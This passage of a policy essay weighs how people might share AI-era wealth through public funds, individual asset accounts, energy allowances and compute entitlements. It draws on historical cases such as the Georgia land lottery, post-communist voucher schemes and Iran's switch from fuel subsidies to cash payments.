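Fortune (2026) asks what would happen to a public fund if AI companies turned out to be unprofitable and their share prices fell. Sanders's office answers that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company. But people who relied on the fund's payments would still lose income.

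The payout rule affects how suddenly payments would fall if the fund lost value. Suppose the fund's value halves at the start of a year and stays there. Sanders's rule uses the average value over a single year, so the payment would halve at once, from about $1,030 to $515. With a five-year average like Alaska's, it would fall by about a tenth of its original level each year for five years. A longer average gives people time to adjust, but the fund would pay out too much for its reduced value in the meantime.

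Norway protects its fund mainly by owning a little of almost everything. Sanders's fund would own half of one industry in one country, and diversifying would be hard without selling shares and giving up votes. Cameron also expects the takeover to reduce the value of the shares, since Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. If the shares fell by 30 per cent, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and its 5 per cent payout would be about $720 per person.

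### What Americans think

In a July 2026 survey by the polling company Verasight, 69 per cent of 1,690 American adults supported forcing AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund. A random sample of that size would have a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The question's description of the policy could matter much more. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists wording effects among the reasons for caution, along with objections about property rights and discouraged investment. "Transfer" and "public" sound milder than "seize" and "government". People might also answer differently if they first heard that the payment would start at about $1,000 a year, or that their own retirement savings held some of the shares.

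## Giving individuals shares or accounts

Alaska's politicians could cut the dividend because the state owns the fund. If every Alaskan owned a piece of the fund, cutting the dividend would mean taking private property. But people who own an asset can sell it, spend the proceeds or lose it to fraud, and ownership may then become concentrated again. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from two cases in which people received assets by chance.

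### A $1,000 account for newborns in Oklahoma

The SEED for Oklahoma Kids trial began in 2007 with a random sample of 2,704 newborns. The state opened a college savings account for each of the 1,358 children in the treatment group and deposited $1,000 in it. The 1,346 in the control group received nothing. Huang, Beverly and colleagues (2021), in *A Long-Term Experiment on Child Development Accounts*, explain that the state owns these accounts and sends the money directly to a college or training programme, so families can't spend it on anything else. Parents in the treatment group could also open accounts of their own, with a $100 starting deposit and, for poorer families, four years of matching payments.

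*Wealth Building and Child Development* (Huang, Sherraden and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 17 years, every child in the treatment group had college savings in the state's plan, compared with 5 per cent of the control group. The treatment group's average was $5,025, nearly three times the control group's. Every child in the treatment group had savings by design, since nobody could cash in the state's deposit.

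The accounts did less to encourage families to save. Of the $5,025, about $2,600 was in the state-owned accounts and about $2,400 was in accounts parents had opened. The control group averaged about $1,700 in such accounts, so the trial added only about $700 per child to families' own accounts, including matching payments and investment gains. These savings were also unequal. Clancy, Beverly and colleagues report that when the children were 14, only 19 per cent had an account opened by a parent, with an average balance of $14,045.

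Mothers in the treatment group had somewhat higher hopes for their children's education, and the children had slightly fewer behaviour problems. Most of these differences are significant only at the 10 per cent level, which one comparison in ten would reach by chance if the accounts had no effect. A third of the mothers didn't answer the survey.

The children turned 18 in 2025. In the first year, 150 of them used a total of $349,550, or about $2,330 each, according to *Oklahoma Gave Babies $1,000 In 529 Plans* (Farrington, 2026). Children from different backgrounds were about equally likely to use the money. But because they couldn't sell the asset, the trial doesn't show how many would have kept it had they been able to sell.

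### The Georgia land lottery

In 1832, the state of Georgia held a lottery for land that belonged to the Cherokee, whom the authorities expelled in 1838. Nearly every eligible white man entered, and about 18,000 tickets won a plot of 160 acres. Black people and Native Americans could not take part. Winners paid an $18 fee to register their claim, but they didn't have to live on the land and could sell it immediately.

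In *Up from Poverty*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) found 14,306 men in the 1850 census who had probably been eligible for the lottery, and matched 1,758 of them to the list of winners. Eighteen years after the lottery, winners were on average about $700 richer than losers. That was close to the median wealth in the sample and about five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that a plot was worth between $464 and $716 in 1850, so winners as a group seem to have kept the value of what they won.

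But the gains were very uneven. The poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers. The median winner was about $200 ahead of the median loser, and the gap exceeded $500 higher up the distribution. The Gini coefficient was therefore higher among winners than among losers.

Bleakley and Ferrie think differences in patience, farming skill or willingness to gamble are a more likely explanation than bad luck alone, but they can't tell which of these mattered most. To wipe out nearly all the poorer winners' gains, bad luck would have had to strike about 15 per cent of them every year, leaving about 80 per cent with almost nothing after a decade. In the 1850s, only about a quarter of very poor men ended the decade in that position. Unclaimed prizes don't explain the difference either, because poor winners had claimed their land about as often as rich ones.

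The census figures cover only land and enslaved people, so they miss any winnings that people held as cash or livestock. The comparison also can't show what would have happened to each man without the prize. Some winners who would otherwise have been poor may have become rich, while other winners took their place among the poor.

### Whether the gains reached the next generation

*Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2016) followed the same families for nearly 50 years. Winners had slightly more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no richer in 1860 or 1870, and their grandchildren were no more likely to be literate or in school in 1880.

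If the winners had divided their extra wealth equally among their children, each child would have been about $140 richer in 1870. Bleakley and Ferrie can rule out a gain that large under reasonable assumptions. By 1870, the abolition of slavery had destroyed much of Southern slaveholders' wealth, which may have erased some of the difference. The sons weren't ahead in 1860 either, but many of their fathers were probably still alive and hadn't left them anything yet.

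Other windfalls also seem to have had little effect on children's education. *The Long Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (2024) finds no apparent effect when homesteaders' land turned out to contain oil, and cites a study of modern lottery winners that found a modest increase in college attendance. In a post-labour economy, income would depend less on education and more on inheritance. The Georgia results suggest that a single grant to parents can't be relied on to provide for their children.

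### Vouchers in Russia

After communism, Russia and Czechoslovakia gave millions of people a claim on state companies. Neither country had a control group, so the evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, but the schemes were far larger.

From October 1992, every Russian citizen, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for company shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, wiping out most people's savings, and many sold their vouchers for a few dollars.

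Employees also had special rights to buy shares in their own companies. At most companies, they chose an option that let workers and managers together buy 51 per cent of the voting shares on favourable terms. An oil worker could get a stake in a valuable company, while a teacher had only a voucher. Managers later bought many of the workers' shares, often cheaply, because workers whose wages were months late needed the money. Hundreds of voucher funds also opened, and many collapsed or disappeared with their investors' money.

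Vouchers were only part of the reason ownership became concentrated. Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which the government gave a few bankers stakes in major oil and metal companies as security for loans. When the government didn't repay, the bankers got the shares cheaply in auctions they largely controlled.

### Vouchers in Czechoslovakia

Czechoslovakia's scheme treated people more equally and made it harder for them to sell immediately. In 1992, any adult citizen could pay 1,035 crowns, roughly a week's average wage, for a book of 1,000 points and use them to bid for shares in about 1,500 companies. About 8.5 million people took part. They couldn't legally sell the points, but they could hand them to an investment fund in return for shares in the fund. The Czech Republic held a second round after the country split in 1993.

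Few people signed up until the funds began to advertise. One company, Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with the university, promised to pay people ten times the price of their book after a year. Funds collected about 70 per cent of the points in the first round. Banks that were still partly state-owned ran many of the largest funds.

Millions of Czechs therefore owned shares, but a few fund managers controlled the companies. Some managers sold a company's assets cheaply to firms they owned, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling". Small shareholders had little legal protection, and the country didn't set up a securities commission until 1998. Harvard's founder moved abroad, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence.

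The ban on selling points stopped people from giving up their claim for a few dollars before they knew what it was worth, but it didn't protect the value of the shares they got. Unlike the many Russians who lost their stake by selling it, many Czechs kept theirs, but in a fund that somebody else had emptied.

### The Alaska Native corporations

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 settled Alaska Natives' land claims in return for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Congress divided the land and money among 12 regional corporations and about 200 village corporations. A thirteenth regional corporation, for people living outside Alaska, received no land. Nearly 80,000 people became shareholders, typically with 100 shares each in a regional corporation.

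The law banned them from selling their shares for 20 years. As the ban neared its end, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. Congress therefore extended the ban indefinitely, but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. None have done so, and half a century after the law passed, the shares still belong mostly to the original owners and their families.

The ban kept ownership spread out but didn't guarantee an income. Several corporations came close to bankruptcy in the 1980s, and some survived partly by selling their tax losses to profitable companies. Others became very successful, so dividends differ greatly between regions. The law reduces these differences by making each regional corporation share 70 per cent of its net income from timber and minerals with the others.

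A more lasting problem is that people born after 18 December 1971 received no shares unless they inherited them or a relative gave them some. Shareholders in several corporations have since voted to issue shares to younger people, which gives older shareholders a smaller part of each dividend. Some of these new shares lapse when the holder dies, so issuing shares to the next generation dilutes dividends less.

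### Trump Accounts

The United States is now giving investment accounts to nearly all its children. Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, hold funds that track American share indices. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and nobody can withdraw the money until the child turns 18. Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026) explains that children born from 2025 to 2028 can also get $1,000 from the government.

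At first, parents had to open the accounts themselves. They had opened 7 million by late July 2026, according to *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says* (Bramwell, 2026). *The Treasury Just Opened 60 Million Investment Accounts in One Day* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Treasury finished automatically opening more than 60 million others on 1 October.

However, a parent still has to claim the account and request the $1,000 separately. EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal calculation that only about 1.7 million children, a quarter of those eligible, had received it by early December. In Oklahoma, where parents didn't have to do anything, every child in the treatment group got the money.

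About 27 million accounts hold more than $9 billion in total, or roughly $330 each, and another 43 million or so are empty. Friends and relatives have contributed $1 billion and the government about $1.7 billion. That leaves more than $6 billion, most of which probably came from philanthropists such as Michael and Susan Dell.

President Trump predicted that children with Trump Accounts would "end up being quite rich by the time they're 18", as ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026) reports. At a return of 7 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. Withdrawing 4 per cent of that each year would provide $135. If a family also added $5,000 every year, the child would have about $173,000, so how much a child has will depend largely on their parents. Few families are likely to add that much. In the first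 five days, 60 per cent of contributions were under $100, according to Datoc (2026), in *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days*.

### Universal basic capital

In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels want everyone to own part of the economy through an individual account in a large investment fund. They prefer this to a universal basic income, which they call a handout that leaves the ownership of capital as unequal as before.

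The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because people without savings would need the government to pay for their first investment, which is also a transfer. But accounts may be harder for a later government to take away. Britain opened 6.3 million Child Trust Funds for children born from 2002 onwards. A new government stopped the scheme in 2011, but children who already had accounts kept them. In April 2023 the accounts were worth £9 billion, of which the government had contributed £2 billion.

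Berggruen and Gardels say this clearly succeeded in encouraging people to save. But some of the increase came from rising share prices, and without a control group we can't tell how much families would have saved anyway. Hundreds of thousands of young adults haven't claimed their accounts, often because they don't know about them.

Several of the models that Berggruen and Gardels admire depend on wages. Employers and employees pay into Australia's and Singapore's retirement funds, for example, so in a post-labour economy the contributions would stop. Berggruen and Gardels recognise that such a fund would need another source of money, and suggest a tax on companies that profit from personal data. According to a study for California, a 1 per cent tax on revenue from personal data would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 per Californian. Berggruen and Gardels expect AI to have increased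 that amount, but it would have to grow enormously to replace wages.

They also mention a proposal to lend each child $1,000 without interest and collect the money after 18 years. If the government borrows at 4.5 per cent, a repayment of $1,000 in 18 years is worth about $450 today, so each loan costs the government about $550. The proposal would also need a rule for cases where the investment is worth less than $1,000 when the loan is due.

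### Losing a stake when there are no wages

A Georgian who lost his winnings could still work, so he was no worse off than if he had never won. But in a post-labour economy, someone who lost their only asset would have no wage to live on or save from.

Today, a person who loses $100,000 can rebuild it in about eight years by saving $10,000 of their wages each year at a return of 7 per cent. Now suppose the same person has no wages, lives on public payments and can save only $1,000 a year. If capital grows by 16 per cent a year, their savings will never reach more than about 6 per cent of what the lost $100,000 would have become.

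Even rare losses would add up if they were permanent. If each year 3 per cent of owners lost or sold their whole stake and never got another, fewer than half would own anything after 25 years. The gap between people who save a lot and people who save little would also be widening.

### Letting people sell, or stopping them

A ban on selling prevents some of these losses, but it also has to stop people from borrowing against their shares and signing over the dividends to the lender. The Alaska Native settlement therefore bans shareholders from pledging their shares as well as selling them.

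Such a ban stops people from using their capital in an emergency or moving it from a badly run company to a better one. An account could let people exchange one investment for another as long as the money stayed inside it. It could also pay out a few per cent a year and allow larger withdrawals only for serious needs.

Existing schemes mostly lock up the money for a limited time or purpose. Connecticut invests $3,200 for each eligible child, which the child can later spend on education, a home or a business, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *Seed Money, Education, and Opportunity* (2025). Trump Accounts become ordinary retirement accounts when the child turns 18, and the owner can then withdraw everything, though often with a tax penalty. These rules suit people who expect to earn a wage as adults, but someone who had to live on the account for 70 years would need the money protected for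 much longer.

### One company or many

If each person owns shares in only one of ten companies and one company fails, a tenth of people lose everything. Spreading each person's shares equally across all ten limits everyone's loss to a tenth. A broad index fund is therefore much safer for people who can't rebuild their savings, although it leaves out most private companies.

An index fund also makes fraud harder. Russians and Czechs had to choose among hundreds of new funds with no track record, when few people knew how shares worked. A government could instead put everyone in the same low-cost fund by default and have an independent custodian hold the shares, so the fund's managers couldn't sell them to themselves. Automatic payments would help people who didn't know they had an account.

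### One grant or one for every birth

A single distribution covers only people alive at the time, as the Alaska Native settlement shows. A grant at birth gives each generation assets, even if their parents have lost everything.

To pay somebody $20,000 a year at a 4 per cent payout, an account needs $500,000. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year. If their accounts grew untouched for 18 years, the grants would cost:

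| Yearly return after inflation | Grant needed at birth | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $247,000 | $890 billion |
| 7% | $148,000 | $530 billion |
| 20% | $18,800 | $68 billion |

At 7 per cent, the cost is less than 2 per cent of today's American GDP. But the first payments would come only after 18 years, and nobody born before the scheme began would receive anything, so most of today's adults would need support from other sources for the rest of their lives.

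## Giving individuals energy or compute directly

An investment account opened at birth pays nothing for 18 years, but a government could give people energy or computing time immediately. They would then have a right to use these scarce inputs, whatever the price. This right is also harder to lose permanently than a share, because someone who sells this month's allowance gets another next month, provided the law bans selling future allowances.

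### Free basic electricity in South Africa

South Africa has offered poor households 50 kilowatt-hours of free electricity a month since 2003. The South African government (2003) chose this amount because the average poor household used no more, but many used so little because they couldn't afford more. PARI's *Restructuring Free Basic Services to Support Equitable Development* (2025), a brief from a Johannesburg research institute, explains that even 150 kilowatt-hours covers only basic lighting, phone charging, some refrigeration and a little cooking. PARI thinks a household needs 350 kilowatt-hours a month to cook every day and heat its water.

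Most eligible households don't get even the 50 kWh. Econ3x3's *Casting some light* (2025) reports that the national budget covered 10.9 million households in 2022, but municipalities registered only 2.6 million as poor and gave free electricity to 1.75 million. By other counts, which define eligibility differently, only about a fifth to a quarter of eligible households benefit.

The money is diverted because it passes through municipalities, which can legally spend it on other things. According to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), the electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, says they do this with much of the R21 billion a year meant for free electricity. Households also have to apply, and Stats SA's *Alleviating poverty* notes that each municipality sets its own criteria. Ramokgopa now wants Eskom, the state power company, to deliver the benefit directly. The government also plans a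 national database linked to its records of social grant recipients.

Econ3x3 describes a study that matched households that received free electricity with similar ones that didn't. Recipients were 3.4 per cent more likely to cook mainly with electricity, 1.9 per cent more likely to own a fridge and 1.3 per cent more likely to be literate. The literacy result is doubtful because a municipality that delivers free electricity may also run its other services better.

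eNCA's *Free Basic Electricity could increase* (2026) reports that the government has proposed raising the allowance to between 200 and 300 kilowatt-hours. PARI values 50 kilowatt-hours at R115. At that price, giving 200 kilowatt-hours to the poorest 7.5 million households would cost about R41 billion a year, and giving 300 to 10 million households would cost R83 billion.

An allowance in kilowatt-hours has an advantage over cash because it provides the same amount of electricity when prices rise. South African electricity tariffs have risen by about 977 per cent since 2007, according to another allAfrica report. A fixed cash payment that bought 50 kilowatt-hours then would now buy fewer than five.

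### How much energy a decent life needs

*Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates that adequate food, housing, health care, education and transport for everyone would take about 15 gigajoules of energy per person a year, or roughly 350 kilowatt-hours a month. PARI's figure happens to be the same, but it is for a whole household and covers only electricity used at home.

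| | Kilowatt-hours per person per month |
|---|---|
| Free basic electricity | 15 |
| Proposed allowance of 200 per household | 59 |
| PARI's 350 per household | 103 |
| Decent life, including energy used to make goods | 350 |
| World energy supply | 1,680 |

The first three rows are based on South Africa's average household of 3.4 people. The last row includes energy that power plants and engines waste as heat, so it overstates what people get to use.

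The world therefore supplies enough energy for everyone to live decently, though the estimate assumes very efficient buildings and vehicles. With today's equipment, people would need considerably more. Free household electricity also covers only part of what people need, because much of the energy goes into growing food, making steel and running hospitals.

### Iran's switch from cheap fuel to cash

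Until December 2010, subsidies let Iranians buy petrol for about 10 cents a litre and diesel for less than 2 cents. People who used the most energy gained the most. *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019) cites official estimates that 70 per cent of the subsidies went to 30 per cent of the population.

The government then raised the prices of fuel, electricity, water and bread by between 75 and 2,000 per cent. In return, it paid households 455,000 rials a month per member, then worth about $45. For an average family, this came to two thirds of the minimum wage. The government had meant to exclude richer households, but so many people objected to how it had classified them that it made everyone eligible.

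In 2011, the payments equalled about 42 per cent of spending by the poorest tenth of urban households and 80 per cent of spending by the poorest tenth of rural ones. For the richest tenth, they equalled 5 per cent of spending in urban households and 10 per cent in rural ones.

Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri (2019), in *Fiscal policy, inequality, and poverty in Iran*, estimate that 12 per cent of Iranians were poor in 2011/12, and that 22 per cent would have been poor without the payments. Their estimate compares the reform with higher prices and no cash, so it doesn't show that people were better off than when fuel was cheap. Karshenas and Tabatabai cite a simulation that compared the reform with the year before and found a smaller fall in poverty, of 4.7 percentage points.

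*Cash instead of subsidy* finds that the reform reduced households' real consumption by 7 to 9 per cent, although poverty and inequality fell during the first two years. Equal payments can reduce poverty without fully compensating the average household, because they are worth much more to the poor.

The higher prices also reduced waste. Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin (2011), in *Iran–The Chronicles of the Subsidy Reform*, estimate that petrol use fell from about 66 million to 54 million litres a day after the price quadrupled. Farzin ran the reform as a deputy minister, and the estimate dates from its first few months. The fall implies that each 1 per cent rise in price reduced use by about 0.15 per cent, which is plausible for drivers who hadn't had time to replace their cars.

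The payments cost far more than the government could afford. Enami and colleagues report that in the first 18 months, the government spent almost twice as much on them as it gained from ending the energy subsidies. It never openly cut the payment, but it didn't raise it with inflation, so the payment had lost 70 per cent of its value by 2017 and about 90 per cent by the end of 2018. *Inflation and the Erosion of the Poverty Reduction Impact* (Enami and Lustig, 2018) estimates that the payments' effect on poverty shrank by about 40 per cent in five years.

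Inflation also eroded the price rises, so fuel became relatively cheap again. Iran has since turned to food coupons, and Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026) reports that the government planned larger ones in October 2026. Radio Farda's *آیا کالابرگ به طرحی غیرقابل اتکا برای مردم و فروشندگان تبدیل می‌شود؟* asks whether the coupons can preserve people's buying power under runaway inflation. Inflation erodes the value of a coupon for a sum of money just as it erodes cash, but not that of a coupon for five kilos of rice, as long as shops have rice.

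### Cash compared with an allowance

Suppose electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and a government can give each person either $35 or 350 kilowatt-hours a month:

| Price per kilowatt-hour | What $35 buys | What 350 kilowatt-hours are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 1,750 kWh | $7 |
| 10 cents | 350 kWh | $35 |
| 30 cents | 117 kWh | $105 |

An energy allowance protects people if energy becomes scarce, but is worth little if energy becomes abundant. A cash payment would give the same protection if the government kept raising it in line with the price of electricity.

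If prices don't change, cash is usually better for the recipient than a transfer in kind. Song shows that people who get cash can buy everything they would have received in kind, or something they prefer, so they are at least as well off. Exceptions include cases where one person's choices harm others, or where people want help to avoid spending the money.

A government may still want to guarantee that everyone uses a minimum amount of a good, for instance so that no child lives in an unheated home. Song finds that the cheapest way to do this is to give people the good directly, provided they can't resell it. With cash, some people would buy less than the minimum, so the government would have to pay more to bring them up to it. In Song's simulation, a guarantee raises the lowest consumption from 2 units to 5, but leaves recipients slightly less satisfied than they would be with cash of the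 same value.

Song also considers giving people points that they can spend only on a good in fixed supply and can't trade. Suppose two people share a fixed amount of energy, and one needs it three times as much because of an illness. Equal points give each of them half, but total satisfaction is highest when the ill person gets three quarters. With logarithmic utility and weights of 3 and 1, the loss from equal points is

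3 ln(0.75/0.5) + ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.52

If the energy were sold to the highest bidder and the ill person were so poor that they could buy only a tenth of it, the loss would be about 4.8. Equal points are therefore much better than a market when the people with the greatest needs are poor. If both people had the same wealth, a market would do better than equal points, because the ill person would spend more on energy.

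### Tradable energy quotas

Letting people sell the energy they don't need avoids some of this loss. The British writer David Fleming proposed such a scheme, called tradable energy quotas, in the 1990s. Every adult gets an equal number of units free, while companies and the government bid for theirs at a weekly auction (Organic Research Centre, 2020). Anyone who buys fuel or electricity must hand over units as well as money, according to Resilience's *Tradable Energy Quotas*. The energy supply or the national carbon budget, whichever is tighter, determines the total number of units.

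Suppose two people each get 100 units a month, and each unit lets them buy a kilowatt-hour of electricity for 15 cents. One uses 60 kilowatt-hours and the other 140, so the low user sells the high user 40 units at 10 cents each. The low user pays $9 for electricity and receives $4 for the units, while the high user pays $21 for electricity and $4 for the units.

The table compares this with a shortage without quotas, in which the electricity price itself rises by the same amount. Neither person changes how much they use.

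| Price of a unit | Low user, with quotas | Low user, without | High user, with quotas | High user, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | pays $5 | pays $15 | pays $25 | pays $35 |
| 50 cents | gains $11 | pays $39 | pays $41 | pays $91 |

Quotas divide the rent from an energy shortage equally among individuals instead of leaving it to the owners of power plants, and the amount each person receives grows automatically as energy becomes scarcer. The government has to issue slightly fewer quota units than there is energy to buy. If it issues more, the units become worthless and the power companies can raise their prices instead.

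Taxing energy and dividing the revenue equally would have the same effect on both people's finances. Chamberlin, Maxey and Hurth (2015) prefer quotas because they doubt that policies based on prices can cut emissions deeply enough and keep public support, though Chamberlin works for a centre that promotes them. Neither policy would help poor people who use more energy than average.

In a post-labour economy, machines might use nine tenths of all energy. The government would then collect most of the rent at the auction, and people would depend on it to pass the money on. The government could avoid this dependence by giving every unit to individuals, so that machine owners had to buy from them.

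### Britain's study of personal carbon trading

No country has tried tradable energy quotas, but the British government studied a similar idea called personal carbon trading. Each adult would get an equal allowance of carbon emissions to cover their household energy and travel. The environment ministry concluded that the idea was "ahead of its time" and expensive, and stopped researching it (Defra, 2008).

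BIEE's *Personal Carbon Trading* (2008), a presentation of the study's findings, estimates that the scheme would cost £700 million to £2 billion to set up and £1 billion to £2 billion a year to run, or roughly £20 to £40 a year for each adult. The benefit from making people more aware of their emissions would be at most £343 million a year. edie's *Defra personal carbon trading ahead of its time* reports that the study found no insurmountable technical obstacles, but that many people thought the scheme would be complicated and inconvenient.

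The Environmental Audit Committee regretted the government's decision in its *Fifth Report* and called for urgent further work. Fawcett (2010) reviewed the research in *Personal carbon trading* and disputed the claim that the public wouldn't accept the policy.

The cost estimates are also out of date. Smart meters and phone payments have spread since 2008, and software could buy and sell units without taking up people's time. In a post-labour economy, machines could run the whole scheme, so opposition from heavy energy users would probably be a bigger obstacle than administrative costs.

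### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman suggested on a 2024 podcast that people might receive "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate to a cause such as cancer research.

At present, even an equal share of all the world's AI chips would be worth little. Epoch AI's figures imply a total of about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or one for every 400 people. Everyone could use a chip for about three and a half minutes a day. If an hour on an H100 rented for $3, each person's share would be worth about $65 a year.

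The entitlement would have to be a percentage of all compute, not a fixed amount. If the total kept doubling every ten months, a fixed allowance would shrink to 1/64 of its original share in five years. Even a percentage would provide a good income only while compute stayed scarce. In Song's model, a fixed stock of chips can lose almost all its rent when technology improves.

Five American companies own most of the chips, so a law or contract would have to make them honour the entitlement. People in other countries would depend on the American government to enforce it, unless their own governments built data centres.

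People could use their compute directly for medical advice or teaching, but they would have to sell some of it to buy food. They would also need a choice of buyers, because if one company owned all the models that could use the compute, it could pay people very little for it.

### Energy as money

In the 1930s, the Technocracy movement, led by the engineer Howard Scott, proposed replacing American money with energy certificates. Engineers would measure how much energy the country could use over a given period and issue every adult an equal number of certificates. The price of each good would be the energy needed to make it. People couldn't save their certificates or give them to anyone else, so nobody could build up a fortune.

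Elon Musk told the investor Nikhil Kamath in 2025 that money would lose its purpose once AI and robots could meet people's needs, and that energy was the true currency. The Technocrats' plan specified who would receive the certificates, but Musk's remark leaves this open. Making energy the currency wouldn't give an income to someone who owned none.

Pricing everything by energy would work only if no other input were scarce. Two identical houses take the same energy to build, even if one is by the sea and the other beside a motorway. At equal prices, far more people would want the house by the sea, so the government would need a queue or a lottery to allocate it. Pricing by energy would also badly misrepresent the cost of today's data centres, where electricity is only about 7 per cent of the total.

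A kilowatt-hour is a poor store of value too. Electricity at noon in a desert isn't worth the same as electricity on a winter night in a city, and batteries lose some of what they store. If solar power became ten times cheaper while the price of bread stayed the same, a loaf would cost ten times as many kilowatt-hours, and savings held in kilowatt-hours would lose most of their value.

### When owners of machines could outbid people

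In *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job*, the writer Dror Poleg also expects energy to become the ultimate currency, but thinks this would help workers because energy would be too valuable to spend on machines doing things people can do. This is Smith's comparative advantage argument with energy as the scarce input, so it runs into the problem Smith identified, that people need energy too.

How much a robot's owner could pay for electricity depends on what the robot's work is worth. In the earlier estimate, a robot and its computing used 1.4 kilowatts and cost about $1.03 an hour in equipment. If an hour of its work sold for $5, the owner could pay up to $2.84 a kilowatt-hour and still break even. At that price, the 350 kilowatt-hours a person needs each month would cost almost $1,000. If robots became so common that an hour of their work sold for $1.50, the owner could pay only about 34 cents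 a kilowatt-hour.

Owners wouldn't have to pay that much if somebody could build more solar farms and sell the electricity for 5 cents. Machines would therefore price people out of energy only during a shortage of power plants or suitable land.

Reserving enough energy for people would only slightly reduce output in the rest of the economy. At 350 kilowatt-hours a month each, everyone alive today would need about 4 terawatts in total. That is 11 per cent of the strictest estimate of what solar power could supply, but only 0.5 per cent of what solar farms like today's could produce if they covered all land. In the earlier model with 100 times as much capital, withdrawing 0.5 per cent of the energy would reduce output by about 0.4 per cent, even with an elasticity of 0.5.

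Reserving electricity for households wouldn't be enough on its own, because farmers and builders would still have to compete with machines for energy. Tradable units could solve this. Suppose a person gets 350 units, uses 100 at home and buys goods that took 250 to make. The makers of those goods have to buy 250 units and add the cost to their prices, but the person can sell their remaining 250 units, which offsets the added cost however expensive energy becomes.

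The reserve would also need physical protection, since an allowance is useless during a blackout. Grid operators would have to cut power to data centres before homes. If that weren't enough, smart meters could limit each home to a basic supply instead of cutting some homes off completely.
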